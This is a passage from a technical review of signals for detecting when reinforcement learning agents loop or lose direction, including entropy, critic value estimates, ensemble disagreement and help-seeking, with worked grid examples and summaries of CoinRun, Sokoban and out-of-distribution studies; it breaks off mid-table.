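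Acting at random in every state can be almost as bad as never acting at random. Ghosh and colleagues show this with a branching path on which the agent repeatedly chooses left or right. The goal is at either the far left or the far right end, and reaching any other end sends the agent back to the start. The best memoryless policy makes its first choice at random, then keeps going in the same direction, so it succeeds on half of its attempts. A deterministic policy takes the same path on every attempt, so it never succeeds if that path leads to the wrong end. If there are ten choices, a policy with a 10% chance of departing from its first direction at each later choice succeeds on only 19% of attempts, and a completely random policy succeeds on 0.1%. The agent should therefore act at random only where it is uncertain.

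Their practical method, LEEP, approximates this with four policies trained on overlapping samples of the training levels. In each state, it gives every action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The combined policy is therefore more random where the four disagree. After training on 200 levels, LEEP got higher returns on new levels than a standard method in three of four games from the Procgen benchmark, including a maze, and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 maze levels, the standard agent ended up worse on new mazes than the random policy it started from, while LEEP avoided this decline. These experiments measured return, not looping, so they are stronger evidence that LEEP helps than that loops caused the failures.

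Zisselman and colleagues tested a more purposeful response to uncertainty. They trained several agents to collect reward and a separate policy to visit as many different states as possible. The system takes the reward-seeking agents' chosen action when they agree, and otherwise follows the exploration policy. After training on 200 mazes, it solved 83% of unseen ones, compared with 66% for the previous best method. Zisselman and colleagues attribute its advantage over LEEP to random actions being a poor way to explore. The exploration policy also transferred well to new mazes. Its training and test scores differed by 1.7%, compared with 38.8% for an agent trained on reward.

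*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) found a similar benefit when agents imitated people who had to explore because the researchers had hidden some task information from them. On new mazes, these agents' test scores rose gradually, while those of agents that imitated fully informed players fell slightly with further training.

Memory can also produce reversals that show competence. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that must leave a room through the one unlocked door out of four. If it misreads the sign showing which door is open, a memoryless agent can push at the same locked door forever, while an adaptive agent tries another. In the paper's city example, an adaptive driver takes an uncertain shortcut and doubles back to the main road if conditions turn out badly. This driver reverses more often than one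 who never leaves the main road, but also has a better chance of a quick journey.

### Searching and patrolling

A systematic search can have almost as high a revisit share as aimless wandering. In a maze with no circular routes, an agent that explores every cell and returns to the start must use each passage twice. For 25 cells, this takes 48 moves, and 24 of the 49 visits are repeats, a share of 0.49 compared with 0.56 in C. But the search has few reversals unless the maze has many dead ends.

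Plotting the number of different cells visited against time helps to identify a search, because the number keeps rising while the agent searches, with pauses when it retraces its steps. In D the number stays at 2 after the first move. In C it reaches 4 after six moves, and the episode is too short to rule out a careful search near the start.

An agent can explore thoroughly without looking for the intended goal. Zisselman and colleagues' exploration policy visited every reachable part of a maze but avoided the goal, because reaching it would have ended the episode and cut off its reward for exploring. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used a strict time limit to filter out back-and-forth movement, stopping runs at 1.5 times the shortest path length. If the goal were hidden, that limit would also interrupt many legitimate searches.

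Patrolling is harder to distinguish from a loop, because the task requires the agent to keep returning to the same places. An agent that patrols the edge of a 3 by 3 block has a revisit share of 1/9 after one lap and 73/81 after ten. It never reverses, and every cycle has length 8. A faulty policy stuck on the same route would have identical scores. To tell them apart, an observer must know what the task requires or intervene to find out what the repetition achieves.

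### Cycles in Sokoban agents

Taufeeque and colleagues made such interventions on an agent that plays Sokoban. The agent's network is recurrent, so it carries information in an internal state from one step to the next. Unlike the memoryless policies described above, the agent can choose a different action when it returns to the same square, because its internal state may have changed.

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. It loses 0.1 points with every step, but a hasty push can make a level unsolvable, so extra time to plan could be worth more than the lost points. Merging overlapping cycles left 13,702, most of which began in the first five steps of a level.

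To see whether planning improved during these cycles, they trained a probe, a simple model that reads the planned box movements from the network's internal activity. They compared its predictions with what the agent later did, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false predictions. At the start of a cycle the score was 51%, compared with 68% at the same time step in episodes where the agent was not cycling. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them. This fits the idea that the agent circles while its plan is unfinished, but a worse plan also has more room to improve, whether or not the agent is cycling.

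The interventions are stronger evidence. The researchers gave the agent six "thinking steps" at the start, during which it kept receiving the same image and its chosen actions had no effect. About 75% of the early cycles disappeared. The extra time also improved the agent's play, with 6.87% of levels going from unsolved to solved and 2.23% from solved to unsolved.

In the most direct test, whenever the agent was about to begin a cycle of a certain length, the researchers made it take that many thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps as it had after the original cycle. The time spent in the cycle therefore affected what the agent did next, but the movement usually did not. Cycles in the remaining levels may have another cause, and the researchers accept that a small fraction may be accidental.

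They also retrained the agent with an extra action that does nothing and is penalised less than moving. As the penalty for waiting fell, the agent waited more often, but the total number of steps it spent waiting or cycling stayed roughly constant. This suggests that training rewards the delay itself, and that the agent walks in circles because the original game had no action for standing still.

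Later work helps explain how the network uses this time. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) forced a Sokoban agent to take five thinking steps in each of 1,000 episodes, and found that the plan improved in every layer of the network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced how such a network builds its plan. The network extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can develop.

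The same agent also walks in circles until the time limit once a level has become unsolvable. When Taufeeque and colleagues compared the retrained agents, they left out cycles after the last box placement, because these would have made the totals depend mainly on the time limit. A revisit share for the whole episode would combine these late cycles with the early ones that improve the plan. Recording when each cycle begins separates the two, although a late start alone does not show that a level is unsolvable.

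## Action entropy and policy entropy

Entropy measures how random the agent's moves are, so it may help to distinguish the apparent noise of episode C from the fixed rule of D. For actions with probabilities p(a), it is

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\,\log_2 p(a)$$

measured in bits. With four possible moves, the entropy is 0 if one move is certain and 2 if all four are equally likely.

The formula gives different quantities depending on which probabilities go into it. Policy entropy uses the probabilities that the agent's network assigns to the actions in a single state. Episode action entropy uses the proportion of each action over a whole episode, ignoring the state in which the agent took it. Observed entropy given the state uses the proportions in each state, then averages the results, weighting each state by how often the agent acted in it. An observer can calculate episode action entropy and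 observed entropy from a trajectory, but policy entropy requires access to the network.

| Measure, in bits | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Episode action entropy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Observed entropy given the cell | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

### Entropy of the observed actions

Episode A contains only moves to the right, so its episode action entropy is 0. In B half the moves go up and half go right, and in D half go right and half go left, so both have an entropy of 1 bit. The measure therefore cannot distinguish the walk to the old goal in B from the oscillation in D.

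Action entropy mostly depends on which directions the agent has to move in. Every shortest path from the start to (4,4) has an entropy of 1 bit, and the shortest path to (4,0) has an entropy of 0, so entropy would fall if the agent adapted perfectly to the new goal. The patrol around a 3 by 3 block (R R U U L L D D) has an entropy of 2 bits, the same as C. An agent that pushes against a wall until time runs out has an entropy of 0.

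Observed entropy is calculated separately for each state the agent leaves, then averaged over all moves. In C the agent leaves (0,0) three times, twice to the right and once upwards, which gives 0.92 bits. It also leaves (1,0) three times, twice to the left and once upwards, which again gives 0.92 bits. It leaves (0,1) and (1,1) once each, so their entropy is 0. The average over the eight moves is 3/8 × 0.92 + 3/8 × 0.92 = 0.69 bits. In D the agent always moves right from (0,0) and left from (1,0), so the observed entropy is 0, as it is for the direct paths in A and B.

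Combining the two measures does not help tell episodes B and D apart, because the difference between action entropy and policy entropy is 1 bit in both. This difference is the mutual information, the amount that knowing the cell helps an observer predict the action.

The zeros for A and B are weak evidence. The agent left each cell only once, and a single action has an entropy of 0 even if the agent chose it at random. Small samples also tend to underestimate entropy. A policy that chooses evenly among four moves has a true entropy of 2 bits, but the observed entropy in a cell averages only 0.75 bits after two visits and 1.11 after three. Pooling many episodes can reduce this error, as long as the environment is the same in all of them.

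Purposeful behaviour can also have high entropy. When the agent fetches an object and brings it home (R R R R L L L L), it moves right and later left from each of three cells, so the observed entropy is 0.75 bits, higher than in C. If the state includes whether the agent is carrying the object, the entropy drops to 0.

### Policy entropy in a loop

A trajectory is weak evidence of the policy entropy behind it. Suppose that in each cell of D the network gives the looping move a probability of 0.28 and the other three moves 0.24 each. The policy entropy is almost 2 bits, which is the maximum for four moves. But if the agent always takes the most probable action in testing, it will oscillate without deviating. A network that gives the looping move a probability of 0.99 would produce the same episode with a policy entropy of only 0.1 bits.

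The table shows how long the loop lasts if the agent samples its actions instead, assuming the other three moves share the remaining probability equally.

| Probability of the looping move | Policy entropy | Average moves until the agent breaks the loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.79 bits | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 bits | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 bits | 100 |

Agents with high policy entropy soon escape loops, so those still looping when a long time limit is reached will tend to have low entropy. An alarm triggered by high policy entropy is therefore most likely to miss the longest-lasting loops. Averaging entropy over the episode makes this worse, because the average counts each low-entropy state once per visit.

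### The argument for entropy as a warning

The argument for using policy entropy as a warning is that an agent learns in training which action is best in familiar states, so its entropy falls there. Entropy should stay higher in states the agent never encounters in training, so high entropy would mean that the agent does not know what to do.

Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, base a detector on this reasoning. They assume that the best behaviour is mostly non-random, and note that the detector would be perfect if every familiar state had lower entropy than every unfamiliar one. They found that average entropy fell during training in all the successful agents they tested, but some familiar states may still have high entropy for good reason, which an average would not show.

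A policy can have high entropy because several actions are equally good. In training on the small grid, moving up and moving right both start a shortest path to (4,4) from any of the 16 cells outside the top row and right-hand column. A policy that chooses evenly between them has an entropy of 1 bit in each of these cells and still arrives in eight moves every time. A threshold of 0.8 bits would flag this agent but not one that oscillates with a probability of 0.9 per move.

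*When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that can separate this ambiguity from unfamiliarity. The method runs the network many times on the same observation, each time switching off a random selection of its units, a technique called dropout. If every run gives two actions equal probability, the state is ambiguous. If half the runs strongly favour one action and half strongly favour the other, the network has too little experience of the state. Both cases give the same average probabilities, whose entropy is 1 bit.

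In general, the entropy of the averaged probabilities $\bar p$ is the sum of two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(p_i \,\|\, \bar p)$$

Here $p_i$ is the set of action probabilities from run $i$, and $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far each run's probabilities are from the average. The $H$ term measures ambiguity, and the $D$ term measures unfamiliarity. Ensembles of separately trained networks allow the same split. However, Monteiro and colleagues use the sum of the two terms to decide when their agent should get help, so an agent with two good routes can still ask for help.

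Many algorithms also reward entropy directly during training. This entropy bonus encourages exploration and discourages the agent from settling on one action too early. For a single decision, the policy that maximises expected reward plus c times the entropy (measured with natural logarithms) gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/c), where Q is the action's value. If one action is worth 1 and three are worth 0, then with c = 0.5 the best action gets a probability of 0.71 and the entropy is 1.32 bits. With c = 0.1, its probability exceeds 0.999 and the entropy is about 0.002 bits. Two agents with the same action values can therefore have very different entropies.

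The entropy bonus has most effect where the actions differ little in value. On open ground, a wrong move may add only a couple of steps, so entropy can remain high even in places the agent has visited thousands of times. An observer should therefore compare an agent's entropy with its own entropy in training, not with a fixed standard. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) divides entropy by its maximum, so it always lies between 0 and 1. This makes agents with different numbers of actions easier to compare, but does not remove the effect of the bonus.

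An agent can have low entropy and still perform badly, even in training. Bonetta and colleagues trained agents that got advice from a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text, whenever their entropy exceeded a threshold. The agents then learned to imitate the advice. In FrozenLake, where the agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole, and EZPoints, an arithmetic game, agents asked for advice at no more than 2.7% of steps, mostly early in training. Yet their best average returns were 0.103 out of 1 in FrozenLake and 0 in EZPoints, where a perfect teacher led to a return of 10. The low request rate may be partly due to the reuse of stored answers in repeated states. Bonetta and colleagues also warn that copying a bad suggestion can make an agent more certain of the mistake, and so less likely to ask again in similar states.

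### Detecting new levels in CoinRun

To find out whether entropy stays higher in unfamiliar states, Sedlmeier and colleagues used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent jumps over pits and avoids enemies to reach a coin at the far right. They trained agents with PPO, a common actor-critic algorithm, in 40 runs of 2.5 million steps, each on only 4 levels. They tested only the agents from the 8 runs in which the return settled at the maximum of 10.

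They ran each agent for about 30,000 steps on its training levels and 10,000 steps on newly generated ones, then used about 10,000 states from each set of levels for the test. They used the AUC to measure how well policy entropy separated the two groups of states. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random state from a new level higher than a random state from a training level. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

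Entropy from the agents' policies after the first of 150 updates gave AUCs between 0.7056 and 0.7844, with a median of 0.74. Entropy from the fully trained policies gave AUCs between 0.5155 and 0.7605, with a median of 0.63. Three detectors that flagged unusual images without using the policy had median AUCs of 0.65, 0.69 and 0.65. Entropy from the early policy usually gave the highest AUC, but one of the image detectors had a higher one in at least one run.

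These results undercut the argument for using entropy as a warning. After one update, the agent had barely started to learn which actions were good in its training levels, so such knowledge cannot explain why its entropy was lower there. As it learned to play those levels perfectly, its entropy became a worse guide to whether a level was new, and in the worst run it was hardly better than guessing.

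Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general visual features, which help distinguish familiar scenes from new ones, and later concentrates on features that matter for reward. They left testing this explanation to future work. Alternatively, the trained agents may have applied what they had learned to the new levels with equal confidence, whether or not it was appropriate. The experiment covers only one game, one algorithm and very few training levels, so agents with more varied training might give different results.

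### New environments and lost direction

Sedlmeier and colleagues labelled a state as positive if it came from a new level, regardless of how the agent behaved there, so even a perfect AUC in this experiment would not have shown that entropy detects loss of direction. States from a new level counted as positive even when the agent ran straight to the coin, and states from a training level would have counted as negative even if the agent got stuck. If an agent played 100 episodes in new levels and lost direction in 20 of them, a perfect detector of new levels would raise an alarm in all 100, and 80 of those would be false alarms for loss of direction.

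A low AUC is equally hard to interpret, because an agent that can play a new level well ought to have low entropy there. Sedlmeier and colleagues recognise this problem and say it would be extremely valuable to distinguish new states that a policy can handle from those it cannot.

Later work on out-of-distribution detection still focuses on changes in the environment. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink et al., 2024) distinguishes sensory anomalies, which change what the agent observes (such as a smudge on a camera), from semantic anomalies, which change how the environment responds to the agent's actions (such as a change in gravity). Neither definition includes reward, so a goal that moves while the sensors and physics stay the same does not fit easily into either.

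*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. None uses policy entropy; they use signals such as unusual states or errors in predicting the next state. Several accurately identified distorted observations, but delayed observations were hard to detect. An agent could lose direction under either disturbance or cope with it, so detecting a changed environment still doesn't show that the agent's behaviour has changed.

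### Agents that ask for help

Experiments in which agents can ask for help come closer to testing whether high entropy means that an agent doesn't know what to do. If high entropy does mean this, advice should be especially useful when entropy is high.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a PPO agent on CoinRun with the coin at the far right, then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The agent tended to jump over the coin and continue to the right-hand wall. When it asked for help, a second agent trained on the test levels chose its next action. They tried five signals for when to ask, each over 1,000 levels:

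- the entropy of the action probabilities
- the probability of the most likely action
- the probability of the action the agent had sampled
- the network's raw score for the most likely action
- the network's raw score for the sampled action

The raw scores, called logits, are the numbers that the network converts into probabilities.

Asking for help improved the results with all five signals, even when the agent asked rarely, and the signals did about equally well. But asking at random, with the same probability at every step, worked significantly better than any of them. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests came earlier in the level, while the expert could still guide the agent to the coin.

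With the five signals, the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall and rarely when it encountered the coin. These requests came too late to warn that the agent had the wrong goal, but they may be better timed as a sign that it had lost direction. In training, the level ended when the agent collected the coin at the wall, so the agent had never stood there with nothing to collect. It could go no further right, and its proxy goal no longer favoured any action. However, Trinh and colleagues did not measure whether the agent's movements at the wall were aimless.

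Their thresholds provide further evidence that moving the coin barely affected the signals overall. They set each threshold at a percentile of the values recorded in training. With a threshold that 20% of training steps had crossed, the agent asked at close to 20% of test steps, and results were similar at other percentiles. If the agent had been more uncertain in the test levels, it would have asked more often. The comparison is not exact, because the expert's actions changed which states the agent reached, but it suggests that the agent pursued its proxy goal about as confidently as it had in training.

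Trinh and colleagues also looked for unusual observations with Deep SVDD, which learns a compact region containing the training data and gives a higher score to anything further from its centre. It was barely better than the action-based signals when applied to raw images. It did about as well as random asking when applied to the agent's internal representation of the image, but the requests it triggered there did not correlate with the coin appearing in the middle of the level.

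To see what a good strategy would look like, they trained two systems on the test levels themselves to decide when the agent should ask. The system that received the raw image asked at 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The system that received the agent's internal representation asked at 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. This suggests that the agent's network did not represent the coin. If so, its action probabilities could not respond to the coin, and no uncertainty measure calculated from them could have detected that the coin had moved.

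### Which signals worked elsewhere

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot manipulation. The agents could hand control to an expert or take it back at any step, but had never worked with one before the test. The researchers chose thresholds without using the test environment, by having a less trained copy of the agent ask the fully trained agent for help on the training tasks. They scored each method by the agent's return minus a penalty for help, averaged over a range of penalty sizes.

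Their signals included entropy, the highest action probability and the margin between the two highest probabilities. These can rank the same states differently. If two actions have a probability of 0.5 each, the margin is 0 and the entropy is 1 bit. If one action has a probability of 0.5 and three others have 1/6 each, the margin is 0.33 and the entropy is 1.79 bits. The first state is more uncertain by margin, the second is more uncertain by entropy, and the highest probability is 0.5 in both.

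No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Signals based on action probabilities or logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments and worked particularly well in a few. Using the highest logit came close to the best attainable score in a maze where the agent must find a key and unlock a door, and using the margin did well in a maze with lava. Danesh and colleagues attribute the latter result to a clear separation between confident navigation and uncertainty near the lethal cells.

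All the methods did poorly in the five robot tasks. In the box-packing task, the best threshold method scored 0.73, while a decision system trained on the test task scored 0.83 with only the agent's action probabilities as input. The probabilities therefore contained useful information that a single threshold on entropy or a similar signal did not capture, although the trained system also benefited from learning from the test task and the expert.

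Monteiro and colleagues tested agents trained on 8 by 8 FrozenLake maps on smaller maps, from 4 by 4 to 7 by 7. Without help, the agents almost never reached the goal. On the 4 by 4 maps, episodes were limited to 100 steps and lasted 47 on average, with a standard deviation of 49. A spread that wide is possible only if nearly half the episodes ran to the limit and most of the others ended within a few steps. The agents therefore failed in two different ways, by looping and by quickly falling into a hole.

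The agents consulted a language model when their combined measure of ambiguity and unfamiliarity crossed a threshold. On the smaller maps, this happened at every step, so the measure did not distinguish looping from falling or show when in the episode the agent went wrong. The average reward on 4 by 4 maps rose to 0.95 with the two largest language models, but the language model reviewed every action in these runs, so the increase is evidence for the value of its advice more than for that of the measure.

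The rate of 100% may not mean that uncertainty was especially high either, because Monteiro and colleagues tuned the thresholds for different language models. Agents trained on 6 by 6 maps consulted the language model at 0% to 55% of steps on new maps of the same size, depending on which model they used. The navigation agent reached the goal in 93% of episodes without help.

Entropy seems more useful for deciding when to give advice during training. Bonetta and colleagues tested this in a card-matching game where the agent needed five correct choices in a row. PPO alone reached a return of 0.007, while PPO with advice at 13.3% of training steps reached the maximum of 1. The adviser scored 0 when it played alone. But advice lowered the agents' return in a lava-crossing task from 0.945 to 0.688. The main comparisons did not include the same amount of advice given at random times, so they do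 not show how much of the benefit came from using entropy to time the advice.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) found that uncertainty measures based on log-probabilities were generally worse at detecting failure in language-model agents than the agent's stated confidence at the final step, which had a mean AUC of 0.85.

### Continuous actions

Sedlmeier and colleagues and Bonetta and colleagues tested entropy only on agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. Policies for continuous actions, such as a steering angle, often use a normal distribution with a mean and a standard deviation σ. Its entropy in bits is

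$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$$

This is 2.05 bits if σ is 1 and −1.27 bits if σ is 0.1. Zero no longer means certainty, and there is no maximum for a completely random choice. The value also depends on the units. Describing the same movements in centimetres instead of metres multiplies σ by 100 and adds 6.64 bits.

Some policies use a single learned σ for all states and vary only the mean. Their policy entropy is the same everywhere, so it cannot indicate a change in the environment. Even when σ varies with the state, entropy can misrepresent what the agent does. Suppose a steering control accepts values from −1 to 1 and treats anything higher as 1. A policy with a mean of 5 and a σ of 1 will turn the wheel fully in one direction at almost every step, but its entropy is 2.05 bits, the same as if the mean were 0.

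A single normal distribution also represents equally good actions poorly. If an obstacle lies straight ahead and the agent could pass it on either side, the distribution can cover both options only by spreading widely around the middle. Its entropy is then high, and its most probable action is to drive into the obstacle.

An observer can divide the range of actions into intervals and use the formula for discrete actions, but the result depends on the number of intervals. Actions spread evenly over the whole range have an entropy of 2 bits with 4 intervals and 4 bits with 16. Dividing the entropy by its maximum gives 1 in both cases, but wide intervals can still hide differences that matter. For example, a robot arm that trembles within one interval would have an observed entropy of 0.

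## Value estimates and ensemble disagreement inside the agent

The critic's value estimate is a separate signal from the actor's policy entropy, and it might fall if the agent has stopped pursuing its goal. Researchers can also train several critics and check whether their predictions still match in a new environment.

### What a critic computes

The value of a state is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

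$$V(s) = E\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the next action, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Some agents have no separate actor. They estimate an action value Q(s, a) for each possible action and take the action with the highest value.

Suppose the small grid gives a reward of 1 for entering the goal and γ is 0.9. An agent d moves from the goal that takes a shortest path then has a value of 0.9^(d − 1). In training the goal is always at (4,4), so a critic can ignore the goal marker, learn one number for each cell, and still be perfectly accurate. The table shows the values such a critic would give in the test episodes.

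| Episode | Value in each cell visited |
| --- | --- |
| A | 0.48, 0.53, 0.59, 0.66, 0.73 |
| B | 0.48, 0.53, 0.59, 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.90, 1.00, then untrained |
| C | 0.48, 0.53, 0.48, 0.53, 0.48, 0.53, 0.59, 0.53, 0.48 |
| D | 0.48, 0.53, 0.48, 0.53, 0.48, 0.53, 0.48, 0.53, 0.48 |

The last cell in B is (4,4). Training episodes ended there, so the critic never had to learn a value for it.

Value collapse here means that, during a test episode, the value estimate falls far below its usual range or stops varying with the state. The term can also describe a training fault in which weight updates drive a network's estimates towards a constant. This fault cannot occur in the test episodes because the weights are fixed.

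By this definition, value does not collapse in any of the four episodes. In C and D it stays at the low end of its usual range because the agent stays near the start, where value was always low. Its failure to rise is more informative. After seven moves, the value is 1.00 in training but 0.53 in C and D. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison for anomaly scores in general, between the score at step 300 of a disturbed episode and the score at the same step of an undisturbed one.

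How much a healthy critic's estimates vary depends on the discount factor. With γ at 0.999, a guaranteed reward 100 steps away is still worth about 90% of its full amount, so an almost flat estimate may be normal. An observer needs to know the range of the critic's estimates during training before calling an estimate collapsed.

### Errors between successive estimates

The prediction error compares the value of a state with what happens one step later:

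$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where s′ is the next state. If the critic is accurate and the agent behaves as it did in training, the error averages zero. Q-learning, a method that learns action values, uses a version of this error in training and shifts each estimate by a fraction of it. In testing no such correction takes place, so a wrong estimate can produce the same error again and again.

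With the critic in the table, every move towards (4,4) has an error of 0, and every unrewarded move away has an error of −0.19 times the current value. In A the first three errors are 0, and the fourth is +0.34 because the reward comes sooner than predicted. In B the first seven errors are 0, and the eighth is −1 plus 0.9 times the critic's output for (4,4), because the predicted reward does not arrive. C and D each have four errors of about −0.1, spread through the episode.

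These errors separate B from C and D only because the critic and the actor in B have learned the same goal. A critic whose values tracked the goal marker would give the start a value of 0.73 in the test. The four upward moves in B would then have errors of −0.14, −0.12, −0.11 and −0.10, although the agent is walking steadily to the old goal.

A run of large errors suggests that the critic's predictions no longer fit the episode. The agent may have lost direction, but it may also be pursuing a goal that the critic's value estimates do not reflect. The environment may now respond differently to its actions, or the critic may be inaccurate in unfamiliar states. Chance can also produce large errors. If the final move of an episode earns a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, an accurate critic predicts 0.5 and is off by 0.5 every time. Those errors are positive as often as negative, so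 a long run of errors with the same sign is stronger evidence of a problem than large errors alone.

Adding up the errors loses much of the information. If each error is discounted according to when it occurs, the sum over an unrewarded episode of T steps is

$$\gamma^T V(s_T) - V(s_0)$$

which depends only on where the agent started, where it finished and how long it took. The sum is −0.27 in both C and D. It is also −0.27 for the agent that patrols a 3 by 3 block and returns to its start, so the total has the same weakness as the net displacement ratio.

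The errors are even less useful if the critic outputs the same value in every state. If that value is 0.5, each unrewarded step has an error of only −0.05, whatever the agent does.

### The critic in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues examined the critic of their CoinRun agent, which had learned to run to the right end of the level and usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere. The actor and critic were separate networks that took input from the same image-processing network.

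To find out what the critic valued, the researchers compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game's levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Since the discount factor γ was 0.999, being closer to the reward can explain only a small part of the increase. The critic may also have learned that an agent near the end has fewer chances left to die.

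The researchers also mapped how sensitive the estimate was to each pixel. It was at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin. They caution that these maps are hard to interpret and that the coin may have had some influence.

The end wall was then made permeable. The agent went through it and continued to the right in all 114 cases. If the actor had pursued what the critic valued most, the agent would have stayed at the wall or returned to it. In a typical episode, the value peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic gave its highest values to being next to the wall. Training levels ended at the wall, so the two never conflicted during training.

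Value can therefore fall while behaviour remains directed. An alarm based on a drop in value would go off as the agent passed through the wall, even though it was still moving steadily to the right. Value can also stay high while the agent pursues the wrong goal. The critic still gave the end of the level a high value when the agent reached it after skipping the coin.

A high value estimate might even coincide with loss of direction. The CoinRun agent that Trinh and colleagues tested asked for help when its action probabilities indicated uncertainty, which happened mostly at the right-hand wall. If its critic resembled the one that Langosco and colleagues studied, its value estimate would have been near its peak at that wall, where the actor was least certain. Recording value estimates and action probabilities in the same episodes would test this.

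### Ensemble disagreement step by step

A single critic can be badly wrong without any sign of it in its output. An ensemble provides a way to check the estimate against others:

1. Train several networks on the same task, starting from different random weights. Each network may also receive a different random sample of the training data.
2. Give every network the same state.
3. Calculate the spread of their outputs, for example the standard deviation.
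4. Compare this spread with its usual size in training.

Suppose five critics give these estimates for two states on the small grid:

| State | Five estimates | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 0.70, 0.72, 0.74, 0.73, 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.014 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.20, 0.90, 0.50, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

The mean for the unfamiliar state is within the usual range of 0.48 to 1, so the mean alone doesn't show that the state is unfamiliar. But the standard deviation is about 19 times as large as in the familiar state. Training brings the critics' estimates closer together where they have plenty of data. Elsewhere, the estimates depend more on each critic's random starting weights and on which data it received.

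*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from this lack of data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that more data cannot remove. Its example is predicting how far cars will travel in a given time. If nobody records the cars' speeds, the distances will seem random however many cars are observed, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the speeds are recorded but every car observed travelled at the same speed, the uncertainty about faster cars is epistemic.

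Disagreement among critics is meant to measure only the lack of data. If a move earns a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, well-trained critics will all predict about 0.5, so they will disagree little even though nobody can predict the next reward. With little data, however, the critics may have seen different rewards by chance, so randomness can still increase their disagreement.

### Disagreement as a detector of new environments

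Sedlmeier and colleagues tested disagreement among estimates of action values. To save computation, they used one network with ten outputs, called heads, which shared two hidden layers. One version of the method also added the output of a fixed, untrained network to make the heads more varied.

Their agents learned to find a goal in a 12 by 4 gridworld, where a wall with two openings separated two rooms. During training, the start was on the left and the goal on the right, but their exact positions changed between episodes. The researchers then moved the range of starts to the right and the range of goals to the left, one column at a time, until the two had swapped sides. In a second task, a lunar lander had to reach a landing pad, which the researchers moved in a similar way.

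The rule flagged a state if ensemble disagreement there exceeded the training average by more than one standard deviation. If disagreement in training were normally distributed, the rule would flag about 16% of familiar states.

The results are F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms. In the gridworld, the versions with ten heads scored from 0.674 for the smallest of the five changes tested to 0.958 for the largest. The best result in the lander task was 0.903. Versions that used dropout instead of heads scored 0.020 to 0.738 in the gridworld and 0.280 to 0.484 in the lander task.

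The heads' lowest gridworld F1 score is weak evidence that disagreement can identify new environments, because a detector that flagged every state would score 0.667 if familiar and new states were equally common. The scores for larger changes are much stronger evidence.

As training continued, disagreement also became better at separating the training grid from the most altered grid. Policy entropy had shown the opposite trend in CoinRun, although the tasks were very different. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) had already found that ensemble-like methods tended to give more reliable estimates than dropout throughout training.

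With the ten-head versions, average returns fell as disagreement rose. This comes closer to detecting failure than recognising a new environment does. However, because the comparison used averages for each set of conditions, it does not show that the agent failed in the episodes with high disagreement within any one set.

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) first looked for altered environments in which their agents failed, then tested detectors in those environments. They changed gravity, masses, lengths and forces in two balancing tasks, and corrupted the images in Pong. Their detectors used ensembles, dropout, and DropConnect, a variant of dropout that switches off connections instead of units.

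Their main results give the best of five trials, which makes the detectors look more reliable than they were. When the pole in the cartpole task was four times its usual length, the ensemble's best AUC was 0.993, but its mean was 0.883, almost the same as DropConnect's mean of 0.880. In the pendulum task, the ensemble's mean AUCs were 0.602 and 0.573, only slightly better than guessing. Dropout averaged 0.614 to 0.684, but on different changes to the pendulum, so the two methods cannot be compared directly.

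The Pong results also show that disagreement does not always rise with the size of a change. These are the ensemble's mean AUCs as the corruption became more severe:

| Corruption | Mildest | Stronger | Strongest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
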